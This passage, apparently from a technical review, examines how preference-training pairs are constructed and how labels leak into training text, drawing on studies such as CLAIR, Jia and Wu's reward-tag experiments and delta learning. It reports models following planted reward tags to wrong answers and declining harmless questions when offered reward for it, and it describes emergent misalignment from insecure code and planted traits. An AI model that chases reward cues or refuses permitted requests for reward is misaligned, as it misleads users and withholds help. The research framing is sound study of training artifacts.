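Similar instructions don't guarantee similar responses either. A request for an unhelpful answer may well produce a shorter one, and some responses contain words that reveal the instruction that produced them. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the model trained with their method answers a question about what Thomas Edison invented with a long paragraph, while the models trained by other methods give one short sentence or less. They present the long answer as clearly more comprehensive, but it credits Edison with the video camera, which he didn't invent.

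### Revising an existing answer

A revision usually keeps the subject and some of the wording of the original, so the chosen and rejected responses have more in common. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues had the model revise each answer four times and used the revisions as SFT data. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, even though the critiques behind it were often inaccurate or exaggerated. With each further revision, preference models trained on human choices rated the answers as less harmful but also less helpful. A preference pair with the original answer as rejected and the last revision as chosen would therefore teach a model to be less helpful as well as less harmful.

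In *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs*, Gallego (2024) made pairs by having the open model Mixtral write, criticise and revise answers. In the safety experiment, about 18% of the revisions still failed a safety check. Even so, DPO on these pairs raised one small model's safety score from 0.04 to 0.94 out of 1, while SFT reached only 0.46. When Gallego used a second model's scores to correct the labels, the safety score reached 0.98. In another experiment, the revisions were meant to make feedback on users' arguments less sycophantic. DPO raised the objectivity score from 2.5 to 4.4, but GPT-4's rating of the feedback's quality fell from 4.60 to 4.10.

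An editor can reduce such side effects by changing as little as possible. In the egg example, the editor could make the chosen response by changing only "twelve" to "six" in the rejected one. Both responses would then have the same compliment, the same exclamation marks and almost the same length, so in the log-linear model of Moya and colleagues the pair would have no direct effect on the weights of those features. The only difference left to learn from would be the cooking time. A developer who also wants the model to drop the compliment would need other pairs.

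D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, turned this idea into a method called CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions). The model being trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes the rejected response. GPT-4-turbo, prompted to act as a teacher improving a student's answer, then minimally revises it to be clearer, more correct and more engaging, and the revision becomes the chosen response. GPT-4-turbo is told to copy everything that needs no correction and not to hint that the result is a revision. The researchers discarded revisions that changed the length too much, which left about 29,000 pairs from 32,000 prompts.

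They compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same prompts. In the on-policy judge dataset, Llama wrote both responses and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one. The off-policy judge dataset used existing responses and ratings from UltraFeedback. In Stronger Preferred, GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer instead of revising Llama's, and this answer was always the chosen response.

The table shows how similar the chosen and rejected responses were and how much training improved the model on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Gains are in percentage points, first on the June 2024 version of the benchmark and then on the August version. Each gain is the best from 18 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) in a training run.

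| Dataset | Tokens in common | Edit distance in characters | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43% | 1,108 | 0.55, 5.05 | 7.65, 5.95 |
| On-policy judge | 39% | 1,258 | 4.00, 5.20 | 4.65, 5.35 |
| Off-policy judge | 18% | 1,203 | 1.10, 4.30 | 0.80, 4.65 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00, −3.10 | −1.70, −4.85 |

APO-zero is a loss function from the same paper. In the notation used above for DPO, it is

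$$L = -\sigma(\beta\rho(y_c)) + \sigma(\beta\rho(y_r))$$

One term of the loss raises the probability of the chosen response and the other lowers that of the rejected response, whereas DPO can also reduce its loss by making both less likely. This matters for CLAIR because the rejected response is Llama's own text, which already has a high probability under Llama, while the chosen response contains GPT-4-turbo's changes, which have a lower one.

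The best evidence for editing is the comparison between CLAIR and Stronger Preferred. In both, GPT-4-turbo produced the chosen response and Llama wrote the rejected one. The main difference is whether GPT-4-turbo edited Llama's answer or wrote a new one, and editing did better with both losses on both versions of the benchmark. With SFT on the chosen responses alone, the new answers did better, producing a gain of 2.45 points on the June version, against 0.65 for the edited ones. GPT-4-turbo's new answers were apparently better examples to imitate, but they differed from Llama's in too many ways to make good pairs.

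The case for CLAIR over ordinary judged pairs is weaker. The 7.65-point gain depends on APO-zero. With standard DPO, the on-policy judged pairs did better than CLAIR on both versions of the benchmark. They also produced the largest gain on AlpacaEval, which uses a model to compare responses. That gain was 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for the best CLAIR run. Picking the best checkpoint makes all the methods look better. Averaged over the whole run, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.93 points on the June benchmark, and CLAIR with DPO lost 1.68.

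Later work supports the broader idea that closely matched pairs are better. Huang and Goyal scored each pair by dividing a reward model's estimate of the quality gap by how different the responses are. They calculated this difference by adding the edit distance to the gap in log-probability under the reference model. Across many training runs, the ratio correlated with improvement on AlpacaEval at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the quality gap alone. When several responses to a prompt were available, picking the pair with the highest ratio also improved the trained models. But Huang and Goyal chose among independently written responses, so they didn't test editing itself.

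### What an edit can leave behind

The edits in CLAIR were less minimal than the name suggests. On average, it took more than 1,100 single-character changes to turn one response into the other, and the pairs shared only slightly more tokens than the on-policy judged pairs did. In one example, GPT-4-turbo corrected a count of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but it also praised the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital" and dropped the question at the end of Llama's answer. The correction is clearly an improvement, while the praise is typical of what a model adds when asked for a more engaging answer.

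GPT-4-turbo made every edit, so the phrases it uses most could also predict which response was chosen. Training on the edited pairs lengthened the models' answers by an average of 966 characters with DPO and 520 with APO-zero, compared with 341 and 484 for the on-policy judged pairs.

Even a one-word edit can leave a clue to whether a sentence is labeled true or false. One dataset that Poliak and colleagues tested contained sentences with one word replaced, and some of the false versions were ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations". Without seeing the originals, the classifier scored 61.1%, compared with 57.5% for always guessing the most common label. Similarly, if a developer makes rejected responses by inserting errors that read awkwardly, the model might learn to avoid clumsy sentences and learn little about factual accuracy.

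### Human edits in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's annotators compared responses from two different models and recorded how strongly they preferred one. They could then improve the preferred response by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback and asking it to try again. This gave some prompts three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the original choice second and the rejected one last. Meta trained its reward model on all three.

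The edited response and the originally chosen one can form a closely matched pair that differs mainly in what the annotator wanted to fix. The edited and rejected responses also differ in those ways, as well as in every other way the two models' writing differs. Editing also helps when both original responses are poor. In conversations where the model used tools such as a search engine, annotators could edit a message if both options had major problems, and the conversation continued from the corrected version. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think Meta's edits were meant more to widen the gap in quality than to keep the two responses similar.

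Meta also ran into a problem with text that appears on both sides of a pair. When the DPO loss included the special tokens that mark the structure of a conversation, the models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of a response or stopped abruptly. Meta attributes this to the loss pushing the probability of the same tokens both up and down. It left these tokens out of the loss and added a small SFT term. Closely edited pairs share much more than formatting. Shared text before the first edit cancels out exactly in the DPO loss, but shared text after it follows different words on each side, so its probabilities can differ and some of the conflict may remain.

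## Labels that leak into the training text

Whoever is asked to write a chosen and a rejected response knows which is which, and most pipelines also store scores and tags. When this information ends up in the training text, it becomes a leaked label. It can appear in the prompt, for example as a score or quality tag beside the right answer. It can also appear in a response, as words that reveal how the response was made or whether it is the chosen or rejected one. A rejected answer might open with "Here is a less honest answer", for instance. A check for labelling errors won't detect these leaks, because every label can still be correct.

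A tag in the prompt leaks the label when it identifies an option that only the chosen response picks. This can happen in multiple-choice questions with a score beside each option. It could also happen in data for training judges, where the prompt contains two responses to compare and might still include their old scores. A tag such as "Quality: high" at the top of a prompt doesn't leak the label, because the chosen and rejected responses share the prompt and the tag applies equally to both.

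### A tag on the correct option

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, tested what models learn from such a tag. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on 8,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In every question, "(Reward: 5)" followed the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" followed each of the others. If the question were "What is 2+2?", the options might read "3 (Reward: 0)", "4 (Reward: 5)" and "5 (Reward: 0)". Their main experiments used SFT to train the models to produce the letter of the correct option. A model could learn to do this by answering the question or by reading the tag.

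To find out which the models had learned, they moved the "(Reward: 5)" tag to a randomly chosen wrong option in 300 new questions and changed nothing else. The models picked that option 97% to 100% of the time. On questions without tags, the same models answered 72% to 78% correctly on average, about 2 to 8 points below models trained without tags. A developer who tested them only on untagged questions would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

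Jia and Wu also trained separate models with "Score", "Temperature" and the made-up word "Florp" in place of "Reward", and each followed its own misplaced tag at least 99% of the time. The wording mattered more when the test tag differed from the training tag. A Qwen3 model trained on "Reward" followed a misplaced "points" tag on 96.0% of questions, "Florp" on 80.7%, "Temperature" on 54.7% and "Cost" on 23.3%. This order changed with the model and the prompt template, although here it seems to follow the words' meanings. Llama models trained on "Reward" followed "Cost" 67.9% of the time on average, with large differences between training runs.

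Two other placements help to separate the models' ability to answer the questions from their reliance on the tag. When the high tag was on a random option, where it carried no information, the models still chose that option at least 99% of the time, and their accuracy fell to between 22% and 26%. When every option had the high tag, so that it no longer singled one out, Qwen3 answered 80% correctly and Llama 74%, so these two could still answer the questions. Gemma answered only 37% correctly.

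Telling the models to ignore the tag hardly helped. With the instruction, Qwen3 got 9 of 300 questions right instead of 4, and Gemma got none right. Jia and Wu tried only one wording of the instruction, so another might work better. When they added an instruction to every training example, the resulting models still followed the misplaced tag more than 99% of the time. This is unsurprising, because the tag was still right in every training example, so training didn't penalize a model for disobeying the instruction.

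The models also followed tags they had never seen. A Qwen3 model trained on reward tags followed misplaced scores out of ten on 97.7% of questions, star ratings on 91.3%, reward-model scores on 86.0% and "Quality: High" on 80.0%. Removing one known field from a deployed model's prompts may therefore not be enough if similar fields remain.

In a more exploratory test, Jia and Wu moved the cue into the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They trained models on ordinary requests with a system prompt offering "5 reward" for completing the request appropriately. At test time, they offered the reward for politely declining to answer and asked harmless questions, such as what colour the sky is on a clear day. Qwen3 and Gemma declined every time, while models trained on the same requests without the offer never did.

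### How reliable and how common the tag has to be

Because a real score would sometimes be wrong, Jia and Wu varied how often the tag marked the correct option, while keeping every training answer correct. They mainly used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that they turned into multiple-choice questions. The models mostly ignored the tag when it was unreliable, but followed it far more often as its reliability increased. Jia and Wu estimated the midpoint of this steep rise at a reliability of about 88% for Llama, 89% for Qwen3 and 94% for Gemma.

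On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3 models trained with a tag that was right half the time followed it to a wrong option on only 5.3% of questions. Models trained with a tag that was always right did so on 94.6%. Being right half the time is well above chance on these questions, but the models trained with that tag scored 91.0% without it, so they had little to gain from following it.

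This fits the log-linear account of DPO, in which a feature gains weight if adding it to the other features improves prediction of the label. On the mathematics problems, models trained with the half-reliable tag got 81% to 87% right without a tag, slightly below the reliability at which tag-following rose sharply. Perhaps models start to rely on a tag once it is right more often than their own answers. Jia and Wu suggest instead that following a tag is easier to learn than solving the problem. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and both could be true.

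Training with the tag also made the models worse at answering mathematics problems without it. Accuracy on untagged questions fell to between 32% and 41% when the tag had always been right in training, and to between 62% and 71% when it had been wrong one time in twenty. Most of these runs trained only a small set of added weights, but a run that updated all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model showed a similar fall, from 89.2% to 32.1%. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was much less affected. Jia and Wu can't say why, because the two experiments also used different prompt templates and training settings.

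A tag can affect what a model learns even if it appears in only a little of the data. In another experiment, only some of the CommonsenseQA training questions had tags, and those tags were always on the correct option. The table shows how often the models answered correctly when the tag was on a wrong option.

| Share of training questions with tags | Qwen3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 81.5% |
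| 1% | 49.6% | 47.8% |
| 2% | 43.8% | 22.6% |
| 5% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 8.0% |

The 1% row had 61 tagged questions out of 6,000. Without tags, all the models trained on these mixtures still answered 81% to 88% of questions correctly. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the models in the top row were tested on more questions than the others, so the drop from 0% to 1% is less certain than the decline in the lower rows.

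In the last of these mixtures, Jia and Wu trained Qwen3 mostly on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and responses. With no tagged questions in the training data, the model followed a misplaced reward tag 59.7% of the time. This rose to 65.3% when tagged questions made up 1% of the data and to 86.0% when they made up 5%. By comparison, models trained on CommonsenseQA without tags followed the misplaced tag on only 12% to 16% of questions in the main experiment. So Qwen3 may have tended to follow such tags before this training, and training on untagged questions may have suppressed the tendency. Jia and Wu didn't measure how often the original models followed the tag, so it's unclear how much of the dependence came from the tagged training.

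### The same tag under DPO

Jia and Wu trained Qwen3 with DPO on the same 8,000 tagged questions. The chosen response was the correct letter, and the rejected response was a random wrong letter. In the log-linear model, "names the tagged option" would be a feature of every chosen response and no rejected response, like the marker that competed with accuracy.

The DPO-trained models began writing out their reasoning and reached the test's eight-token limit before answering. Jia and Wu therefore looked at the score each model gave each option letter as its next token. The table shows how often the wrong option under test scored highest, with the tag on it and with no tags.

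| Training | Tag on the wrong option | No tags |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99.0% | 6.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 80.9% | 6.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 61.9% | 14.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 17.3% | 17.3% |

At β = 0.5, the letter A had the highest score on all 300 questions. The 17.3% in the last row is therefore just the share of questions in which the wrong option under test was A, and doesn't measure the tag's effect. A was also favoured at β = 0.1, where it scored highest on about three quarters of the untagged questions, but the tag still had a clear effect. When the tagged wrong option wasn't A, it scored highest 52% to 58% of the time.

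A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model, so it may have learned less of everything, including how to answer the questions. The results therefore don't show that a larger β protects against leaked labels. Accuracy on completed answers would help to settle whether it does, but Jia and Wu don't have it for the DPO models. The gap between SFT and DPO is also hard to interpret, because SFT used ten times the learning rate.

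The experiment shows that DPO can pick up a tag from the prompt, but it covers one model and single-letter responses, where the only thing to learn is which option to name. Two full-length answers differ in many other ways, and a model could learn from those differences instead of the tag or rely on the tag less.

### Words that reveal a response's role

Suppose a developer wants to teach honesty and asks a model for an honest and a less honest answer to a user's question, "Did you check these figures against the original report?" The chosen response is "No, I don't have the report. I only checked that the columns add up." The rejected response is "Here is a less honest answer: Yes, I checked every figure and they all match."

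A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each successive token, so the log-ratio of the rejected response splits into two parts:

$$\rho(y_r) = \rho(\text{preface}) + \rho(\text{lie} \mid \text{preface})$$

The first part concerns the words "Here is a less honest answer:" and the second concerns the lie, given that those words have come before it. Suppose the preface is seven tokens long and training makes each of them about 17 times less likely. This lowers the rejected response's log-ratio by 20. With β = 0.1, the margin rises to 2 and the loss falls to 0.127, even if the probabilities of all the other tokens in both responses stay the same. The pair's gradient then has less than a quarter of its original weight, although the model has only learned to avoid a preface that it probably wasn't writing anyway.

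The rest of the training signal is also partly misdirected. It lowers the probability of a lie that follows a preface announcing it, but dishonest answers in real use have no such preface. Some of the lesson should carry over because the same weights produce both kinds of lie, but the pair never directly trains the model against unannounced ones. Deleting the preface before training fixes this and takes very little work.

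No published experiment appears to have compared models trained on full-length preference pairs with and without a preface like this, so the size of the effect is unknown. Jia and Wu come closest to testing descriptive wording instead of a tag. They trained a Qwen3 model on questions in which the correct option had a short extra description and no reward score. When they moved the description to a wrong option, the model chose that option 99.8% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a model trained without descriptions. But the description was in the prompt, and the model only had to name a letter.

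Moya and colleagues' emoji task put the cue inside full responses, and the model came to rely on it heavily. A sentence stating the response's role would be a stronger cue than the emoji count, which usually but not always favoured the safe response. However, the model had only one billion parameters, and the test measured which of two given responses it preferred, not what it would write itself.

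Training can teach a model to repeat phrases that reveal how the chosen responses were made. If many chosen responses open with "Here is the corrected version:", the model becomes more likely to use that opening, and users may see it in answers that aren't corrections. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues guarded against this by telling GPT-4-turbo not to hint that its text was a revision.

A small number of pairs can be enough to teach such wording. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) made new pairs for 5% of the prompts in Olmo 3's preference data. In one version, the chosen responses mentioned goblins and the rejected ones were normal answers. After training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters mentioned goblins in half of its responses to one set of test prompts. The researchers had also rewritten 5% of the earlier SFT data to include goblins, because preference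 training has little to build on if a model almost never mentions them. It is therefore unclear how much of the effect came from DPO.

### How often generators repeat their instructions

Besides adding an easily spotted preface like "Here is a less honest answer", generators can scatter words from their instructions through the text. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, measured this in synthetic patents for assistive technology, such as hearing implants and smart prosthetics, a field they divided into 64 categories. Six open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters wrote extra training texts for a classifier, from prompts that named the categories each text should fit. At least one category name appeared in 79% to 91% of the synthetic texts, depending on the generator, compared with 50% of 165 real patents. Texts from Qwen3-4B named 1.72 categories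 on average, compared with 0.67 for the real patents.

To test whether the classifier depended on these names, Yousefiramandi and Cooney replaced them all with a placeholder in both the training and test texts and retrained it. Its micro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added categories, fell from 0.702 to 0.654. The score of a classifier trained on the real patents alone fell from 0.120 to 0.109, so the gain from adding synthetic text shrank only from 0.582 to 0.545. The categories whose names the generators overused most also weren't the ones that improved most. The researchers conclude that the names explain a minority of the gain.

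Most of the gain came from having more training examples of any kind, which makes the result less reassuring than it sounds. A classifier trained on the 165 real patents, repeated until the dataset was as large as the one with synthetic text, scored 0.678. Using synthetic text instead of repetition raised the score by only 0.024, and masking the names lowered it by twice that much. Masking might have lowered the score for the repeated patents just as much, since half of them contain category names too. That comparison wasn't run with masked names, so the names could account for all of the synthetic text's advantage or none of it.

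They also generated a new set of texts after removing the category names from the generators' instructions. With these texts, the same classifier scored 0.593, down from 0.693. A second classifier, ModernBERT, fell from 0.622 to 0.417. It had first scored 0.029, but much of that larger drop came from a numerical fault in one training setup, which was then corrected. The remaining drop may have little to do with leaked names, because a generator with vaguer instructions also writes less relevant text. The instructions still included real patents from the right categories as examples, so some of the vocabulary could have leaked through those.

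Category names can belong in a patent, since real patents for cochlear implants often use that term. But a dishonest answer almost never includes a statement that it is dishonest. Repeating words from the instructions could therefore do more harm in preference pairs, where those words would have almost no connection to the behaviour the pair is meant to teach.

### Leaks without a telltale word

Some giveaways don't depend on any particular wording. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes preference pairs for training a judge, in which each response contains a written critique and a verdict. A model wrote the chosen responses by arguing for the correct verdict and the rejected ones by arguing, as instructed, for a wrong verdict. While filtering the data for quality, the team found that the critique and verdict disagreed in 23.7% of the rejected responses and 0.8% of the chosen ones, presumably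 because the model sometimes argued for the right answer despite its instructions. A judge in training could tell chosen from rejected in many of those pairs by checking whether the critique matched the verdict, without working out which verdict was correct. Those pairs would then teach it to be consistent, which is useful, but little else.

Processing the text after collection can also create a leak. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a dataset of legal cases used to predict outcomes from extracted facts. The researchers read 20 cases from one part of the dataset and found that five had invented facts. The original documents for those five were forms for sending a case back by agreement, which contained no facts to extract. Four of the five had the positive outcome, so the invented text was a clue to the label.

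The researchers then removed 2,639 of the 52,841 cases, 94% of which had the positive outcome. The score of a predictor based on wording fell from 0.740 to 0.719, while the strongest predictor's score fell only from 0.784 to 0.782. Searching the original documents would not have found this leak, because the text that revealed the outcome wasn't in them. These labels were court outcomes, but a preference dataset could acquire the same flaw if, for example, a model reformatted all the responses and filled in missing details mostly in the rejected ones.

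### When the prompt explains the response

Code can leak a label through its comments and variable names. In 2025, Betley and colleagues introduced a dataset of insecure code that became well known because models trained on it also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) prints an example from the dataset. The user wants help with a script that fetches alerts from a web address, and the response supplies a filter to restrict which addresses the script accepts. The filter checks only how an address begins, so an attacker could get past it by adding to the end of an approved one. The response is bare code with nothing to draw attention to the flaw, and the filter has the ordinary name "allowed_urls". If it had been called "unsafe_filter", or if a comment had pointed out the weakness, a model could have learned to connect insecure code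 with those words.

An explanation in the prompt can change what a model learns, even if the code stays insecure. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a control experiment in which the training data presented the insecure code as for educational purposes. Models trained on this data didn't develop the wider bad behaviour, probably because the request already explained the flaws, so the models had less to learn about how to behave in general.

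Bhalla and colleagues used this effect on purpose. They added an instruction to the training prompts asking for the trait they had planted, such as talking about goblins, and left the instruction out when they tested the model. The trait then appeared much less often than after ordinary DPO on the same pairs. The same thing could happen by accident to a trait the developer wants. If the words "Answer honestly" remain in the prompts of an honesty dataset, the model may learn to be honest mainly when asked.

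## Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

Delta learning gives a stronger and a weaker model the same prompt and labels the stronger model's response as chosen. Neither model is told to write a bad answer, so the rejected response can't repeat that instruction. The method has worked well in some large training runs. In other experiments it has produced almost no improvement, possibly because each model's habits appear only in the chosen responses or only in the rejected ones.

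### Improving a model with weaker ones

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a pair can improve a model as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one, even if both are worse than what the model already writes. If this is right, DPO on such pairs should improve the model, while SFT on the same chosen responses should have no effect or make it worse.

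In their simplest test, they used the number of bold section headings in a response as a stand-in for quality. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses with two or three headings, fewer than it normally produced.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |
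| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |

SFT moved the model towards three headings. DPO moved it the other way, until it turned nearly every word into a heading, even though the pairs differed by a single heading and no response had more than three. This supports the hypothesis, but DPO would presumably exaggerate an unwanted difference just as easily.

The effects were much smaller with ordinary responses. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The 8B model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own responses instead lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

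The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that has had SFT but no preference training. The usual next step is DPO on the Tülu 3 preference data. Models of up to about 70 billion parameters wrote the responses in that data, and GPT-4o scored them. The scoring alone cost around $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took the responses from pairs of small models. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks.

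| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

Data from the best pair of small models worked as well as the judged data. Training helped even when the chosen responses came from a model that scored 11 points below Tülu. When GPT-4o relabelled the best of these datasets, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave a slightly lower average of 62.9, so the size rule probably mislabelled many pairs without visibly harming the results.

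Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Training on the two teachers' answers moves the student along the difference between their directions, $\theta_c - \theta_r$. Part of this difference points in the correct direction, because the stronger teacher is closer to it than the weaker one. The rest comes from the teachers' errors. With so many dimensions, these are almost always close to perpendicular to the student's own errors, so at first they do little to reduce its accuracy.

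The improvement in the theorem can be small, and further training can reverse it. In the paper's example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. If all the errors are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, it falls towards 57%, below both teachers. Collecting more pairs doesn't prevent this, because the same two teachers make the same errors throughout the dataset.

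A larger model can also be worse in some ways. Qwen 3B scores 57.6 for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, while Qwen 1.5B scores 71.1. Tülu's average score was 90.1 before DPO. It fell to 79.1 with the Tülu 3 data and to 74.7 with the Qwen 3B-over-1.5B pairs. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu learned the wrong lesson about safety from these pairs. Blank and colleagues report a similar side effect for sycophancy.

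### Delta learning in later models

Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs came from two Qwen3 models that were much further apart in size than the models in Geng and colleagues' main experiment. The Olmo team made such pairs for both the chat model and Olmo 3 Think, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Olmo 3* reports that reinforcement learning improved the Think model more after DPO than directly after SFT.

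Preference data that worked for one model may not work for another, as the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) shows. Instella is a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Its developers trained it with DPO on 150,000 of the Olmo 3 Think pairs. The loss converged normally, but the model did worse on benchmarks than before DPO. The same recipe caused no such drop in a dense model, which has no separate experts.

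They traced the problem to load balancing, which spreads tokens evenly across the experts and which they had tuned for the higher learning rates of earlier training. DPO changed the top expert for 54% of tokens with load balancing on and 5% with it off. With it off, DPO improved the model's responses without harming its reasoning. Without this second run, it would have been easy to blame the pairs for the problem.

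### Whether the chosen response or the gap matters more

According to the delta learning hypothesis, a model learns mainly from the gap between the responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They too started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement.

One study collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and varied the rank of either the chosen or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. In pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts, when the worst response was always rejected, choosing the best response instead of the second-worst raised the trained model's AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best response was always chosen, rejecting the worst response instead of the second-best raised the score only from 33.6 to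 36.5.

Improving the chosen response while the rejected one stays the same also widens the gap between them, so this comparison can't show whether the better response or the wider gap is responsible. A further experiment used datasets in which one changed while the other stayed roughly constant. Better chosen responses raised AlpacaEval scores by 7.1 and 8.7 points when the gaps were similar, while wider gaps raised them by only 0.8 and 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical. This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen response matters apart from its effect on the gap.

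Geng and colleagues tested the same question with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Performance rose with the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered when they came from a model much weaker than Tülu. Once that model was about as good as Tülu, switching to a stronger one brought little further benefit.

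The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Pan and colleagues found their largest effects on AlpacaEval. When they improved the chosen responses and held the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses roughly constant, scores on GSM8K math problems rose by only 0.7 and 2.8 points. Geng and colleagues averaged scores on 11 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, so an eight-point gain on AlpacaEval alone would raise their average by only 0.7 points. Pan and colleagues also measured quality with a reward model, which may score some of the same stylistic features highly as the AlpacaEval judge does.

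Pan and colleagues give a formula that helps to reconcile the findings. If $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the probabilities with which the chosen and rejected generators write a response, a model that minimises the DPO loss perfectly satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, this reduces to $\pi_c$, so the model learns to imitate the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues infer that DPO is unlikely to produce responses much better than the chosen ones. In one of their experiments, the model being trained generated new rejected responses throughout training, and DPO did about as well as SFT on the chosen responses alone.

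But the formula gives a different result when the rejected responses come from a weaker model. Suppose that, before training, the model shows its working in 50% of its answers, while the chosen generator does so in 40% and the rejected generator in 20%, and nothing else differs. With $\beta$ = 1, the trained model would show its working in 73% of answers, up from 50% and far above the chosen generator's 40%. At the more usual $\beta$ of 0.1, it would do so almost always. An actual training run stops well short of this optimum, but Geng and colleagues observed a change in the same direction.

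### The gap in reasoning models

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried the method on mathematical reasoning with Nemotron-8B, a model trained to reason step by step. One dataset paired correct and incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. The other used solutions from the 7-billion-parameter s1 model as the chosen responses and solutions from its 3-billion-parameter version as the rejected ones, without checking any answers. DPO produced similar gains with both datasets, while SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made Nemotron worse.

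Lee and colleagues then kept the 3-billion-parameter model for the rejected solutions and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. Scores in mathematics, the subject of the training data, hardly changed, while scores in science and programming improved steadily. They attribute this to the widening gap, but the chosen solutions were also getting better in absolute terms, so Pan and colleagues' explanation fits equally well.

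To find out what the model was learning from the gap between paired responses, Lee and colleagues used a single generator, Nemotron-4B, and varied which response in the pair had the right final answer. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% in mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% after it. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, but even the reverse produced a small gain. They conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer.

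That conclusion seems too strong for this experiment. Both solutions came from the same model, and there is no obvious reason why its incorrect solutions should contain better reasoning than its correct ones. The researchers also selected the best checkpoint from each run, which could produce small gains regardless of the labels, and they had no control with random labels. When Geng and colleagues reversed the labels on their pairs, performance fell.

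The results on selecting pairs are more useful. A judge rated each solution on five qualities, including factual accuracy and the logical flow between steps. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in any one of these qualities worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Logical flow was the most reliable criterion, although at the smallest sample size, 87% of the pairs it selected were also selected by the rating for overall strategy. A developer who can afford to run a judge could therefore generate many cheap pairs and keep only about a third of them.

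### How bad the rejected response should be

Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that using the worst response as the rejected one works poorly when there are many candidates, even though it widens the gap in quality. They drew many responses to each prompt from the model being trained and scored them with a reward model. The scores roughly followed a normal distribution, so the researchers picked seven positions along it and tested all 21 pairings. Training worked best when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the mean.

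Whether taking the worst response does harm depends on the number of candidates. The lowest of 25 to 30 normally distributed scores is on average about two standard deviations below the mean, so taking the worst response does no harm. The lowest of 400 is about three below. The worst of several hundred responses is probably obviously broken, and a model learns little from a pair it can already tell apart.

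A very small generator can produce the same problem with just one response per prompt. In the datasets of Geng and colleagues, the weaker models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so the rejected responses were longer on average than the chosen ones (1,318 tokens versus 777 for the Qwen 1.5B-over-0.5B pairs).

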